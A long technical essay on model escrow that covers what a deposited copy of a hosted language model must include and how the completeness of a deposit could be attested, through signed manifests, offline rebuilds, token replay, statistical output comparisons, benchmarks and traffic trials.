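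The guide's examples also show how a well-formed list can mislead. One gives a Qwen model's chat template only as "ChatML", the name of a common format, but K2's failures came from much finer details, such as an undeclared option and an empty field. The Qwen example also lists the model at one revision of its repository and the tokenizer at another. In a sample training stack, one library's version is 2.19.3 in one field and 2.29.2 in the next. These are only illustrations, but a real manifest with the same flaws would look just as well-formed.

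Automatic tools can check the form of such a list more easily than its content. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) describes using an OWASP tool to generate lists for models on Hugging Face, then checking that each list was valid JSON with the expected headings. The tool reads only what the repository makes public. A tool like this would have recorded K2's faulty template as it was and missed the Enforcer.

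The broadest list comes from the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which published minimum elements for an AI bill of materials in May 2026. Its seven groups of elements cover more of the component table than either openness framework does. Besides models and datasets, they include the flow of data between a system's parts, the outside services it calls, the libraries and firmware it runs on, its input and output filters, and measures such as latency and throughput. They leave out system prompts, sampling settings and reference outputs. The list is voluntary, and France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, expects it to change as the technology does (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026).

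The G7 list covers descriptions of components, but a recipient needs the components themselves. For example, the list includes the tokenizer's type but not the tokenizer file. It also allows an author to mark a version or checksum as unknown. That is reasonable for a company describing somebody else's model, but not for a depositor describing its own. CycloneDX entries often give a package's address on a public site that a recipient may no longer be able to reach. A deposit's manifest should therefore point to files inside the deposit and give a checksum for each.

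*Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) extends these lists with a group for the roles of developers, subject experts and review boards, and another for hardware that separates the machines used in development from those that serve the model. A recipient could learn from the list of roles how many kinds of specialist to hire, which few depositors would think to mention, though the list can't transfer what the original staff know.

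### The hosted model as a "service object"

All these schemes start from the parts. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, start from what a customer receives. They define a hosted model as a service object with eight elements:

S = (v, p, π, W, C, L, R, t).

| Element | Meaning | After release to a recipient |
|---|---|---|
| v | Model variant | Stays as deposited |
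| p | Provider | Changes from the developer to the recipient |
| π | Protocol, the format of requests and replies | Must stay the same, or the recipient's programs break |
| W | Context policy, which limits the length of the input | Depends on the recipient's memory |
| C | Prices | Become the cost of chips, power and staff |
| L | Latency and throughput | Depend on kernels and chips |
| R | Reliability, and how easily programs recover from errors | Depends on the recipient's operators |
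| t | Time of measurement | Stops at the date of the deposit |

Only *v* has much to do with the weights. The other elements are also part of the "deployed capability", and the protocol is the easiest to forget. Li and colleagues tested 18 providers of open-weight models at the end of 2025. On average, 12.2 of them offered each model through an interface in OpenAI's format, but only 3.6 offered it in Anthropic's. If the port's programs send requests in Anthropic's format, the deposit needs a server that accepts them, or the port has to rewrite its programs during the emergency.

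Error messages are part of the same problem. Some providers answered a failed request with the status code for success and an empty reply. A booking program can't tell from this whether the request failed or the model returned an empty answer. The study doesn't report how often these faults occurred. Its data come from one company's platform, and several of its authors work for that company, which sells the service of choosing between providers. However, it would be easy for anyone to check for the faults.

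Li and colleagues also treat the context limit as a condition that a job either meets or doesn't. A copy that accepts only half the context needed for a 100,000-token review can't do the review. They also found that customers kept using older models after newer ones came out, perhaps because they had already tested their software against the older ones. If the recipient's ministries do the same, the escrow holder should keep the earlier deposits when a new one arrives.

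A customer can measure nearly all eight elements of the definition without learning what produces them, so a depositor can't use it to decide what to hand over. The definition also leaves out the quality of the answers. Two copies could agree on all eight elements while one of them had a faulty kernel. Li and colleagues also warn that a provider's name for a model doesn't prove which weights the provider is running.

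### Training data and training code

Both openness frameworks emphasize training materials, but an escrow can do without most of them. Training uses the data to adjust the weights, and once it ends, the engine answers requests using the weights without referring back to the data. A copy with no training data therefore meets the first three standards as well as one with all of it.

Maintaining a model seldom requires its original training data. Fixing an engine, writing a kernel for a new chip or updating a tool requires source code for those programs and no training data. People who change the model itself usually fine-tune it, which means training the finished weights a little further on new examples. The Open Source Initiative, defending its definition of open source AI against the complaint that it should require the training data, argues that the data is important for studying a model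 but isn't the equivalent of source code, because practitioners don't necessarily use it when they modify a trained model.

Retraining from scratch would need all the data, but few recipients could attempt it. Suppose a recipient has 176 GPUs, the size of DeepSeek's smallest pair of prefill and decode units, and each performs about 10^15 operations a second. A model trained with 10^27 operations would take

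10^27 / (176 × 10^15) ≈ 5.7 × 10^9 seconds,

or about 180 years. A recipient that could do it in a few months would hardly need the escrow. The data could also help outside states to break the promise in Forethought's sketch not to train above that size.

A complete deposit includes a few training materials. The recipient needs fine-tuning code that reproduces the rounding in the developer's number format, because further training without it would undo the kind of adaptation to that format that OpenAI gave gpt-oss. The recipient also needs example conversations in the model's own template and a description of the tools the model trained with. The main exception to leaving out training data is the classifiers' training examples, which the recipient will need to keep the classifiers up to date.

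### A trillion weights at four bits

The sizes of these items bear no relation to their importance. Take a model with a trillion weights, stored in 4 bits each:

10^12 × 4 bits = 4 × 10^12 bits = 500 GB.

A trillion weights stored at four bits each take 500 GB, which fits on one ordinary solid-state drive and takes 67 minutes to copy at one gigabit per second. Real four-bit models take slightly more room. The larger gpt-oss model averages about 4.46 bits per weight, including its scales and 16-bit arrays, and at that rate a trillion weights take 558 GB.

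To answer at full speed, the chips must hold all the weights in their own memory. Seven GPUs with 80 GB each have 560 GB, which in the second case would leave 2 GB for everything else. The usual server has eight, with 640 GB, and the KV cache has to fit in what is left. Suppose the model has 60 layers and stores, for each token in each layer, 8 keys and 8 values of 128 numbers at 16 bits (2 bytes). A conversation of 128,000 tokens then needs

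60 × 16 × 128 × 2 bytes × 128,000 ≈ 31.5 GB.

The eight GPUs have room for four such conversations at once if the weights take 500 GB, and for two if they take 558 GB. Eight GPUs are therefore the minimum for a demonstration, and an office of any size needs more. At 8 bits per weight, the weights alone would take 1,000 GB, so the practical minimum would be two servers with 16 GPUs in total, the number that Moonshot's guide gives for Kimi K2.

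The next table lists plausible assumed sizes for the rest of the deposit. It omits the classifiers and companion models, which are mostly weights themselves.

| Item | Size (MB) | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Main weights | 500,000 | 94.6% |
| Engine container with its libraries | 20,000 | 3.8% |
| Reference outputs | 8,000 | 1.5% |
| GPU driver | 500 | 0.09% |
| Harness | 200 | 0.04% |
| Tokenizer | 25 | 0.005% |
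| Model code and kernel source | 10 | 0.002% |
| Template, sampling settings, system prompts | 0.2 | 0.00004% |

The reference outputs are large because they include probabilities. They consist of 10,000 answers of 5,000 tokens each, with 8 bytes for each of the 20 most likely tokens at each position. Most of the container is public software. The developer's files, in the last three rows, total about 35 MB, or less than 0.01% of the deposit. The last row makes up only about one byte in 2.6 million, but a mistake there can make most of the model's tool calls fail.

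An inspector can't tell from a deposit's size whether it is complete, because the parts most likely to be missing are small. They also cost almost nothing to store, so a depositor can't cite expense as a reason for leaving them out.

### The depositor's objections

Depositors have better reasons than expense to withhold material, including protecting trade secrets. The model code reveals the architecture, and the kernels may contain years of work that also speeds up the developer's next model. A recipient might share these secrets with the developer's rivals.

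The objection is weak for the small files. A depositor that has agreed to hand over the weights has already given up its most valuable secret, and withholding a chat template protects little while making the weights useless. The objection is stronger for kernels, and strongest for training code, which would help a rival build other models. For kernels, the depositor could supply compiled programs for use on the day of release and put the source code in a separate package, which the escrow holder would release only if the interruption lasted, say, six months. The recipient could run the model at once but could not repair the kernels until then, so this arrangement suits a short interruption better than a permanent one.

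Even a willing depositor may need licences from third parties to include some items, such as a chip maker's library, a dataset of harmful examples or another company's search tool. If the owner refuses, the manifest should name the missing item and a tested substitute. Governments can also withhold permission. A US order like that of June 2026 might forbid the release itself, so the recipient would want any export licence granted before the copy leaves the country, and the copy kept somewhere the order can't reach.

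Privacy creates a similar problem for reference outputs. Real conversations make the best tests, but they belong partly to the customers who had them. The depositor can instead record conversations from test accounts that imitate real customers, or the recipient can contribute its own.

The most serious objection to a complete deposit is security, because it is more useful than bare weights to a thief as well as to the recipient. One answer is for the escrow holder to keep the weights in one place and a second holder to keep the 35 MB of small files in another. A thief who took only the weights would then face the same problems as a recipient of bare weights, without the help a recipient could get. This would delay the thief, but how long depends on the model. With gpt-oss, a thief who tried GPT-4o's tokenizer would be most of the way to using the model. Dividing the deposit also makes it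 easier for the two parts to get out of sync. Encrypting all of it and splitting the key among several parties, as in Forethought's sketch, gives stronger protection against theft but none against misuse after release.

A sealed appliance would address more of these objections at once. The depositor would install the model on locked machines in the recipient's country. The machines would answer requests but would not let anyone read the weights, kernels or classifiers. Some recent chips can keep data encrypted outside the processor, so the protection would not rely on physical locks alone. The escrow holder would keep the key that starts the machines. The classifiers would stay on, and nobody would have to reassemble the service, because its engineers would already have tested it on the same chips.

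An appliance would also have suited the suspension of June 2026. The escrow holder could have started it on the first day and stopped it when the order ended 18 days later, without transferring any weights, so the parties would not have needed a waiting period.

The sealed appliance doesn't meet the fourth standard. The recipient couldn't fix a fault, adjust a classifier or move the model to new machines when the old ones wore out. It would also have to trust that the depositor had left no hidden way to switch the appliance off. If the chips must contact their maker before they will decrypt anything, the appliance depends on one more live service that a government can order shut. The seal only delays a state that has the machines in its own building and enough time to attack them.

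The two arrangements could be combined, with the appliance covering the first months of an interruption and the full files released if service has not resumed by a date set in the agreement. A state that has closed its own frontier programme should expect to need the files, and should start training people to use them while the depositor is still willing to teach them.

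## How completeness could be attested

An attestation is a signed statement in which a named party vouches for a particular fact. In a model escrow, the recipient wants someone to vouch that the deposit is complete. Even if the parties accept that the weights are genuine and not those of a weaker model, they must still find out whether anything else the model needs is missing. The methods below start with a signed list of files and end with a side-by-side comparison with the live service. Each is more convincing and more expensive than the one before.

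### Signed manifests

The easiest method is to sign the manifest. The depositor computes a checksum for every file, lists the checksums and signs the list with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the depositor signed this list and that no file has changed since. One signature covers the weights, configuration files, tokenizer and datasets. OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, publishes a format for this.

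*Caleta* (2026), a paper about a tool for running models locally, points out that the check is only as reliable as the source of the expected checksums. If the files and an unsigned checksum list arrive in one delivery, someone who tampered with the delivery could have replaced both. A signature helps only if the escrow holder got the depositor's public key by another route, such as in person when the parties signed the agreement.

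A manifest can also record the conditions under which a model ran. A sample in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* lists the batch size, number format, chip and quantization alongside the model's checksum. A depositor could record the same details for each version of its live service.

A valid signature proves that the holder has exactly the files listed in the depositor's manifest, but the recipient has to trust the depositor that the manifest is complete. Someone who copied K2's public repository on the day of the vLLM engineer's first run could have signed a valid manifest that left out the Enforcer.

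### Provenance records from the production build

A provenance record is an account of how a program file was built. It names the build machine, source code, settings and components used. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes in-toto, a common framework for such records, as a way for users to check that a file was produced by the expected steps. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification for what a build record must contain. At level 1 the record exists, but anyone could forge it. At level 2 the build service signs it. At level 3 the service also keeps the signing key away from the people whose software it builds.

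Suppose the depositor's build service records a checksum when it builds the engine container that the live servers run. The escrow holder can then compute the checksum of the deposited container, and if the two match, the deposit contains the production engine. The holder can also check that the deposit includes each recorded component.

That component list may have gaps, because SLSA requires only "best effort" completeness, even at level 3. An early draft of the specification had a fourth level, which required a full list and a build that could not pull in anything undeclared. SLSA now describes these as possible additions. SLSA's working draft *dependency provenance* would add a signed record for each outside component when a company takes it in, and the inventory for a release would point to all of these records. SLSA also says that it offers no solution to malicious producers of closed-source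 software, such as a sealed model.

A bigger problem is that a build record shows how a file was made but not which files are in use. The cases here suggest that an escrow would also need a deployment record, which is not part of SLSA. This would be a signed list of every program and settings file on the servers that handled customers' requests in a given week. The escrow holder would then look for anything on that list that the manifest lacks. For example, the port authority's service might run a gateway, a template renderer, an engine, a parser, a harness and a classifier, while the manifest lists all but the gateway and the harness. This check would probably have caught K2's renaming of old tool-call identifiers.

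The list would miss settings that staff change in a database while the service is running, such as a classifier's threshold. It also comes from the depositor's own systems, so the recipient has to trust the people who run them. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) warns against automatically treating any of these records as proof that a system meets its requirements.

### A rebuild with the network off

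In ordinary software escrow, the better checks have an outsider compile the deposit. A model needs a longer procedure, which could go like this:

1. The escrow holder copies the deposit onto machines that have never held the depositor's software, and disconnects them from the network.
2. Engineers who do not work for the depositor check every file against the manifest.
3. They build the engine, kernels, harness and tools from source, using only the written instructions.
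4. They load the weights and confirm that the engine used every array and did not look for one that is absent.
5. They pass recorded conversations through the template and tokenizer and compare the token numbers with the recorded ones.
6. They run recorded requests from start to finish, including tool calls, and save the results.
7. They write down every question they had to ask the depositor. The depositor adds the answers to the deposit, and a new team starts again from step 1.

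Step 5 is the most useful for the effort it takes. It involves no randomness, so the numbers should match exactly, and even one wrong token is a fault. It would have caught the missing markers in vLLM's first run of K2 within minutes.

The network stays off because a download that works today may not work on the day of release. SLSA gives the example of Mimemagic, a package whose producer removed it from a public repository without warning. Any build that relied on downloading it would have failed.

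A successful rebuild proves that the deposit is enough to produce a running system. The recipient no longer has to take the depositor's word for that, but must trust the engineers, the compilers and the chip maker's libraries, which usually come without source code. The depositor may object to showing the engineers its code. SLSA says that owners of closed-source software often won't accept giving their code to several independent rebuilders. The objection is weaker in an escrow, where the depositor has already agreed that the recipient may get the code one day, but the engineers would see it before any breach of the agreement. To limit that exposure, they could work on the escrow holder's premises and leave their notes there.

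The rebuilt system might still behave differently from the one customers use, so the next step is to compare the two.

### Replaying tokens

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, describe how to check somebody else's copy of a model from the tokens it produced. Their method removes the randomness of sampling by sharing it. Many engines, including vLLM, sample by adding a random number to each token's score and picking the highest total:

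total_i = score_i + T × noise_i,

where *T* is the temperature. An engine generates the noise from a seed, so anyone who has the seed can generate the same noise. The checker feeds the finished text through its own copy in one pass, adds the same noise to its own scores, and sees whether it would have picked the same token at each position. If it would have picked a different one, the gap between the two totals measures the disagreement.

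In an escrow, the rebuilt copy is judged against the live service. In an invented example, the service runs at a temperature of 1 and sometimes begins an answer with "43" and sometimes with "The", while the rebuilt copy has a slightly faulty kernel.

| Token | Noise | Service's score | Service's total | Copy's score | Copy's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 0.2 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 6.3 | 6.5 |
| The | 0.9 | 5.5 | 6.4 | 5.4 | 6.3 |

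The service picked "The", but the copy would have picked "43", which it scored 6.5 against 6.3 for "The", a gap of 0.2. A single gap this small isn't evidence that the copy differs from the service's model, because ordinary rounding can also produce it. The method therefore averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average for copies known to be good. In the experiments, over 98% of tokens matched between two good copies.

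Karvonen and colleagues tested three models of 8 to 30 billion parameters with deliberately introduced faults. The table gives results for Qwen3-30B, the hardest of the three. Each figure is the chance that a batch of tokens from a faulty copy has a higher average gap than a batch from a good one, so 0.50 is no better than guessing and 1.00 is perfect detection.

| Fault | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
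|---|---|---|---|
| Weights at 4 bits instead of 16 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| KV cache at 8 bits | 0.83 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

Ten thousand tokens is only 20 answers of 500 tokens, so the test takes very little compute for anything except the small temperature change. That change was harder to detect because the test had to accept good copies on two types of GPU, and the differences between the GPUs hid the effect. When the checker used the same GPUs and software as the copy under test, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the smallest faults. This is another reason for a depositor to record its reference outputs on the kind of chip the recipient uses.

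Someone also has to choose which copies count as good. For Qwen3-30B, Hugging Face's software produced gaps as large as those from an 8-bit KV cache, so the researchers left that software out of the set of good copies. The parties to an escrow would have to make a similar choice, preferably before they see the rebuilt copy's results.

In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues also tried the method on five companies that host Llama 3.1 8B. They sent the hosts 2,000 prompts at a temperature of zero, which needs no seed, and replayed about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's outputs were close to those of an unmodified 16-bit copy, and SiliconFlow's resembled those of an 8-bit copy, which is what it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older Llama chat template with an older system prompt. The researchers think this explains much of the two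 hosts' divergence, but they did not separate its effect from other causes.

This result is the most relevant to a deposit because the replay detected a difference in the text around the model. It could do so because the researchers started from their prompts as sent. An escrow holder should do the same, and should also replay the service's own token sequences.

The method needs the weights, which an escrow holder has but most customers of closed models do not. It also needs the seeds, so the depositor has to save them while recording. A test at a temperature of zero needs no seeds, but a dishonest host could run a good copy for such requests and a cheaper one for the rest. Karvonen and colleagues had not tested speculative decoding, and they expect the service would have to record how it arrived at each token. If the service used K2's Enforcer for constrained decoding and the copy did not,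 the copy would occasionally prefer a forbidden token by a wide margin. An average over all tokens might hide that, so the escrow holder should also look at the largest gaps.

If the depositor cooperates fully, it can also save a compressed record of the model's activations. With that record, two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights. But the activations cover only the model's calculation, so a wrong sampling setting would not change them.

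Engines that always give the same numbers would make this simpler. *Vosti* (2026) describes one that produces bit-for-bit identical scores for a given model and deployment, however it groups requests or uses its cache. If the live service and the copy both ran such an engine on the same chips, any difference in their scores would indicate a fault. The live service would have to adopt the engine before this check could be used.

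### Comparing distributions of answers

Some depositors won't release seeds or token records, but the test in *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) needs only the finished text. It compares many answers to the same prompts from two sources to check whether both sets could have come from one model in one configuration.

Their best test counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. Suppose two answers from the live service agree on average at 20 of 50 positions, two from the copy agree at 22, and one from each agrees at only 16. The distance between the sources is

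20 + 22 − 2 × 16 = 10.

If the sources were the same, the three averages would be equal apart from chance, and the distance would be near zero. To see whether 10 is unusually large, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two piles many times and recompute the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance of 10 or more, the sources probably differ.

With 25 prompts and about 10 answers to each, the test detected changes such as quantization and watermarking (a hidden statistical pattern in the text) in a median of 77.4% of attempts. It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit arithmetic. The researchers then tested 31 endpoints from nine companies selling access to Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar per audit. Eleven differed from Meta's published weights. One of the three researchers co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints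 all passed. The paper discloses this and says that Together did not see the work in advance.

The test compared each endpoint with a 16-bit and a 32-bit copy and flagged only endpoints that differed from both. The same precaution makes sense for an escrow. *API-TAIL* (2026) argues that an audit against a single reference confuses legitimate deployment choices with cheating, and Anthropic's experience shows that one model can have several server configurations at once. The depositor could record each configuration separately, and the escrowed copy would pass if it matched any configuration the agreement accepts.

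*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) notes that system prompts and sampling settings also change the distribution of answers when the model stays the same. These differences cause false alarms for an auditor who suspects a swapped model, but an escrow holder who knows the weights are right would want to detect them.

A detected difference may still be harmless. In the Llama audit, the measured distance between two sources correlated only moderately with the difference in their scores on programming problems. The recipient therefore also needs to know how well the copy performs.

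### Benchmarks and long tasks

Small falls in a benchmark score take a surprising number of questions to detect. Suppose the live service scores 80% and the copy's true level is 77%. The parties want at most a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching the fall. If each side answers its own random set of questions, each needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) / 0.03² ≈ 2,900.

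The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the chance of catching the fall.

Putting the same questions to both saves most of the work, because questions that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. If the two sides get different results on 10% of questions,

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 − 0.03²) / 0.03² ≈ 860.

About 86 of the 860 results would differ, with the service right on 56 of those and the copy right on 30. Random sampling makes two copies disagree more often, and if they disagree on 20% of results, the number needed rises to about 1,700.

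The conclusion also depends on who has the burden of proof. With 200 questions a side, the first design would detect the three-point fall only about one time in nine, so a depositor who wanted to pass would propose a short test. The recipient should instead require evidence that the copy is no more than three points worse. If the copy is as good as the original, this takes about 2,200 separate questions a side, allowing a 5% chance of passing a copy that is exactly three points worse. Under this requirement, a short test would usually fail even a copy as good as the original.

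Running more benchmarks makes a false alarm more likely. If each of 20 independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a perfect copy has about a 64% chance of failing at least one. The usual remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. Both sides should also use the same scoring program, since Verma lists scoring among the stages that can change a reported result when the model hasn't changed.

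Long agent tasks are too expensive to run by the thousand. The tester can instead look for one kind of event, a job that stops because some part is missing, and count how many jobs pass without it. If each job had a chance *p* of hitting such a gap, the chance of seeing none in *n* jobs would be (1 − p)^n. Setting that equal to 5% gives the largest *p* that is still plausible:

p ≈ 3 / n.

If 300 jobs run without hitting a gap, the recipient can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of similar jobs would hit one. With 30 such jobs, the limit is 10%. The tester has to read the logs to distinguish gaps from the ordinary reasons agents fail jobs.

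*AgentReplay* (2026), a study of how to compare the speed of serving systems, replays recorded sessions because agents vary so much between runs. An escrow holder could measure the copy's speed the same way, using the recorded tokens and waiting times for tools. It could also test behaviour by giving the copy the recorded conversation up to each step and checking its next action. This avoids a common problem with live runs, where the copy makes a tool call that the service never made, so the recording has no result for it. Some jobs should still run live in a rebuilt sandbox, because a copy could choose well at every recorded step and still fail to recover from its own mistakes.

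### Parts that no test touches

All these comparisons can overlook a missing part, because it causes a difference only when a request needs it. Suppose the copy lacks a step that repairs conversations begun on another company's model. A benchmark that includes no such conversations will show no loss, whether it has 860 questions or 860,000. The 3/n rule has the same limit, since it covers only jobs like those in the test.

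If the tester draws requests at random from live traffic, the number needed depends on how often the missing part comes into play:

| Share of requests that use the part | Requests needed for a 95% chance of including at least one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 0.8% | 373 |
| 0.03% | About 10,000 |
| 0.001% | About 300,000 |

In August 2025, Anthropic initially sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, and it expected its hidden safeguard on Fable 5 to affect 0.03% of traffic. Even if a sample of 10,000 requests included an affected one, probably no one would notice that its answer was slightly weaker.

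Honest depositors have the same trouble, because no single employee may know everything the service does. Anthropic's engineers removed a workaround without knowing it was hiding a second fault.

An escrow holder can at least measure how much of the deposit its tests cover. It could log which files and lines of code the rebuilt copy used during the tests. If the copy never opened the weights of the biology classifier, the tests did not check that classifier. The holder could also remove known parts from spare copies of the deposit, without telling the testers, and count how many removals they notice. If they notice 16 of 20 and have also found four real gaps, a rough estimate is that there were 4 / 0.8 = 5 real gaps, so one is still missing from their list. Software testers use the same method with deliberately inserted errors. The estimate assumes that real gaps are as easy to notice as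 planted ones, but steps that nobody remembers are probably harder to notice.

### Finding the steps nobody listed

Four methods could reveal unlisted steps. Hardware attestation is based on published work. The other three, which test a deposit using recorded traffic, staff exchange or a trial with real users, are inferences from the cases.

Recorded production traffic is the simplest basis for attesting completeness. The depositor would save a random sample of requests as they enter its systems and the replies as they leave. Everything the service does happens in between, including steps that no employee would think to list. A random sample would contain few rare requests, so the depositor should add recordings of unusual traffic, such as very long conversations and requests in each interface format. The depositor would also need the customers' consent.

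In a staff exchange, engineers from the rebuild team would spend a few weeks with the people who keep the live service running. Engineers learn which obscure components matter when they make repairs, and the vLLM engineer learned of K2's renaming step only by asking Moonshot's staff. Interviews can uncover some of the same information. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for checking many kinds of claim. An interviewer could ask several engineers separately to describe what happens to one request, and compare their accounts. Staff may leave out what they consider a trade secret, and the answers go out of date.

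In hardware attestation, a processor with a trusted execution environment computes a checksum of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key inside the chip. Scher and Thiergart propose using such environments to show that the code and weights under evaluation are the same as those in deployment. An escrow holder could use the same evidence to show that the live servers run the files in the deposit. This is attractive because output comparisons are imperfect. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study in which Cai and colleagues turned to hardware attestation after simple comparisons failed because honest copies also vary.

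The signature covers only the machines that sign. K2's renaming step could run on an ordinary web server in front of the GPUs, and the GPUs would sign a correct statement that omitted it. The parties would have to extend the scheme to every machine that handles a request. They also have to trust the chip maker, and Scher and Thiergart warn that existing AI chips may not withstand attack by a well-resourced state, such as a depositor's government.

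The most demanding remedy is to make the depositor serve some of its own customers from the deposited copy. Outside engineers would build the copy from the deposit, on machines with no access to the depositor's internal network, and the depositor would send it 1% of live requests. Suppose the service gets 10 million requests a day, and a missing part raises the share of failed tool calls from 0.5% to 1%. About 4,700 requests each to the original service and the copy are enough to detect that, and 1% of the traffic would give the copy that many in a little over an hour. Because the requests come from customers, nobody has to guess which ones to test. The depositor would also have a commercial reason to repair any gap, since its own customers would complain.

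During the trial, the depositor should fix problems only by changing the deposit, because otherwise it would be supporting the copy from outside. The copy should handle whole conversations, and the 1% should include customers with special access, who may depend on different classifiers. The program that divides the traffic stays outside the copy, so somebody would have to check separately what else it does. Customers might have to agree to let outsiders handle their data. Running the trial continuously might take more GPUs than a recipient had planned to buy before a cut-off. Running it for a week each quarter would cost less and would catch most changes to the harness and prompts.

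Scher and Thiergart also suggest that an AI system that both sides trust could inspect something secret and report only an agreed result, though they think this depends on favourable progress in AI. For an escrow, the system could read the depositor's production code and return only the names of steps missing from the manifest, so the depositor would not have to show its code to a foreign engineer.

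### A draft attestation

in-toto's *Statement layer specification* gives a useful skeleton for the document itself. It ties a claim to particular files by their checksums, so nobody can reuse the statement for a later deposit. The draft below adds what a recipient would need to know about the tests. All the details are invented. Each party signs only for what it did or saw.

| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
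| Deposit | Deposit 7, containing 41,208 files. All reflect the live service at midnight UTC on 1 September 2026. The checksum of the signed manifest is attached. |
| What the engineers built | The engine, kernels, harness, tools, parser and classifier server, from source. They used the weights, tokenizer, GPU driver and NVIDIA's libraries as deposited. |
| Who built it | Five engineers from an independent laboratory. None has worked for the depositor in the past five years. |
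| Hardware | Two servers with eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs each. Neither had held the depositor's software before, and neither had a network connection. |
| Help from the depositor | The first team asked 14 questions. The depositor added the answers to the deposit. A second team then repeated the build in nine days without contacting the depositor. |
| Text handling | The copy produced the recorded token numbers for all 10,000 conversations in a random sample of live traffic. |
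| Token replay | Over 1 million tokens, the average gap was within the range that the depositor's own servers show when compared with one another. |
| Benchmark | On the same 1,000 questions, the copy scored 79.4% and the live service 80.1%. The 95% range for the true difference runs from 2.7 points worse to 1.3 points better. The agreement allows 3 points worse. |
| Long tasks | The copy ran 300 agent jobs from the customer's first message. None stopped because a part was missing, so the 95% upper limit for similar jobs is 1%. |
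| Reach of the tests | The tests used 93% of the deposited files. The list of unused files is attached. The testers noticed 16 of 20 parts that the escrow holder had secretly removed. |
| Left out by agreement | The web search service, a licensed news archive and the training data. The manifest names a tested substitute for the search service. |
| Not tested | Image input, more than 200 simultaneous users, and any chip other than the H200. |
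| Accepted on the depositor's word | That its list of programs in the live service is complete, and that the recordings came from the service its customers use. |
| Expiry | After 90 days, or sooner if the depositor changes the model, engine, template or classifiers in the live service. |
| Signatures | The laboratory for the build and tests, the escrow holder for the storage and the secret removals, and the depositor for the list of programs and the recordings. |
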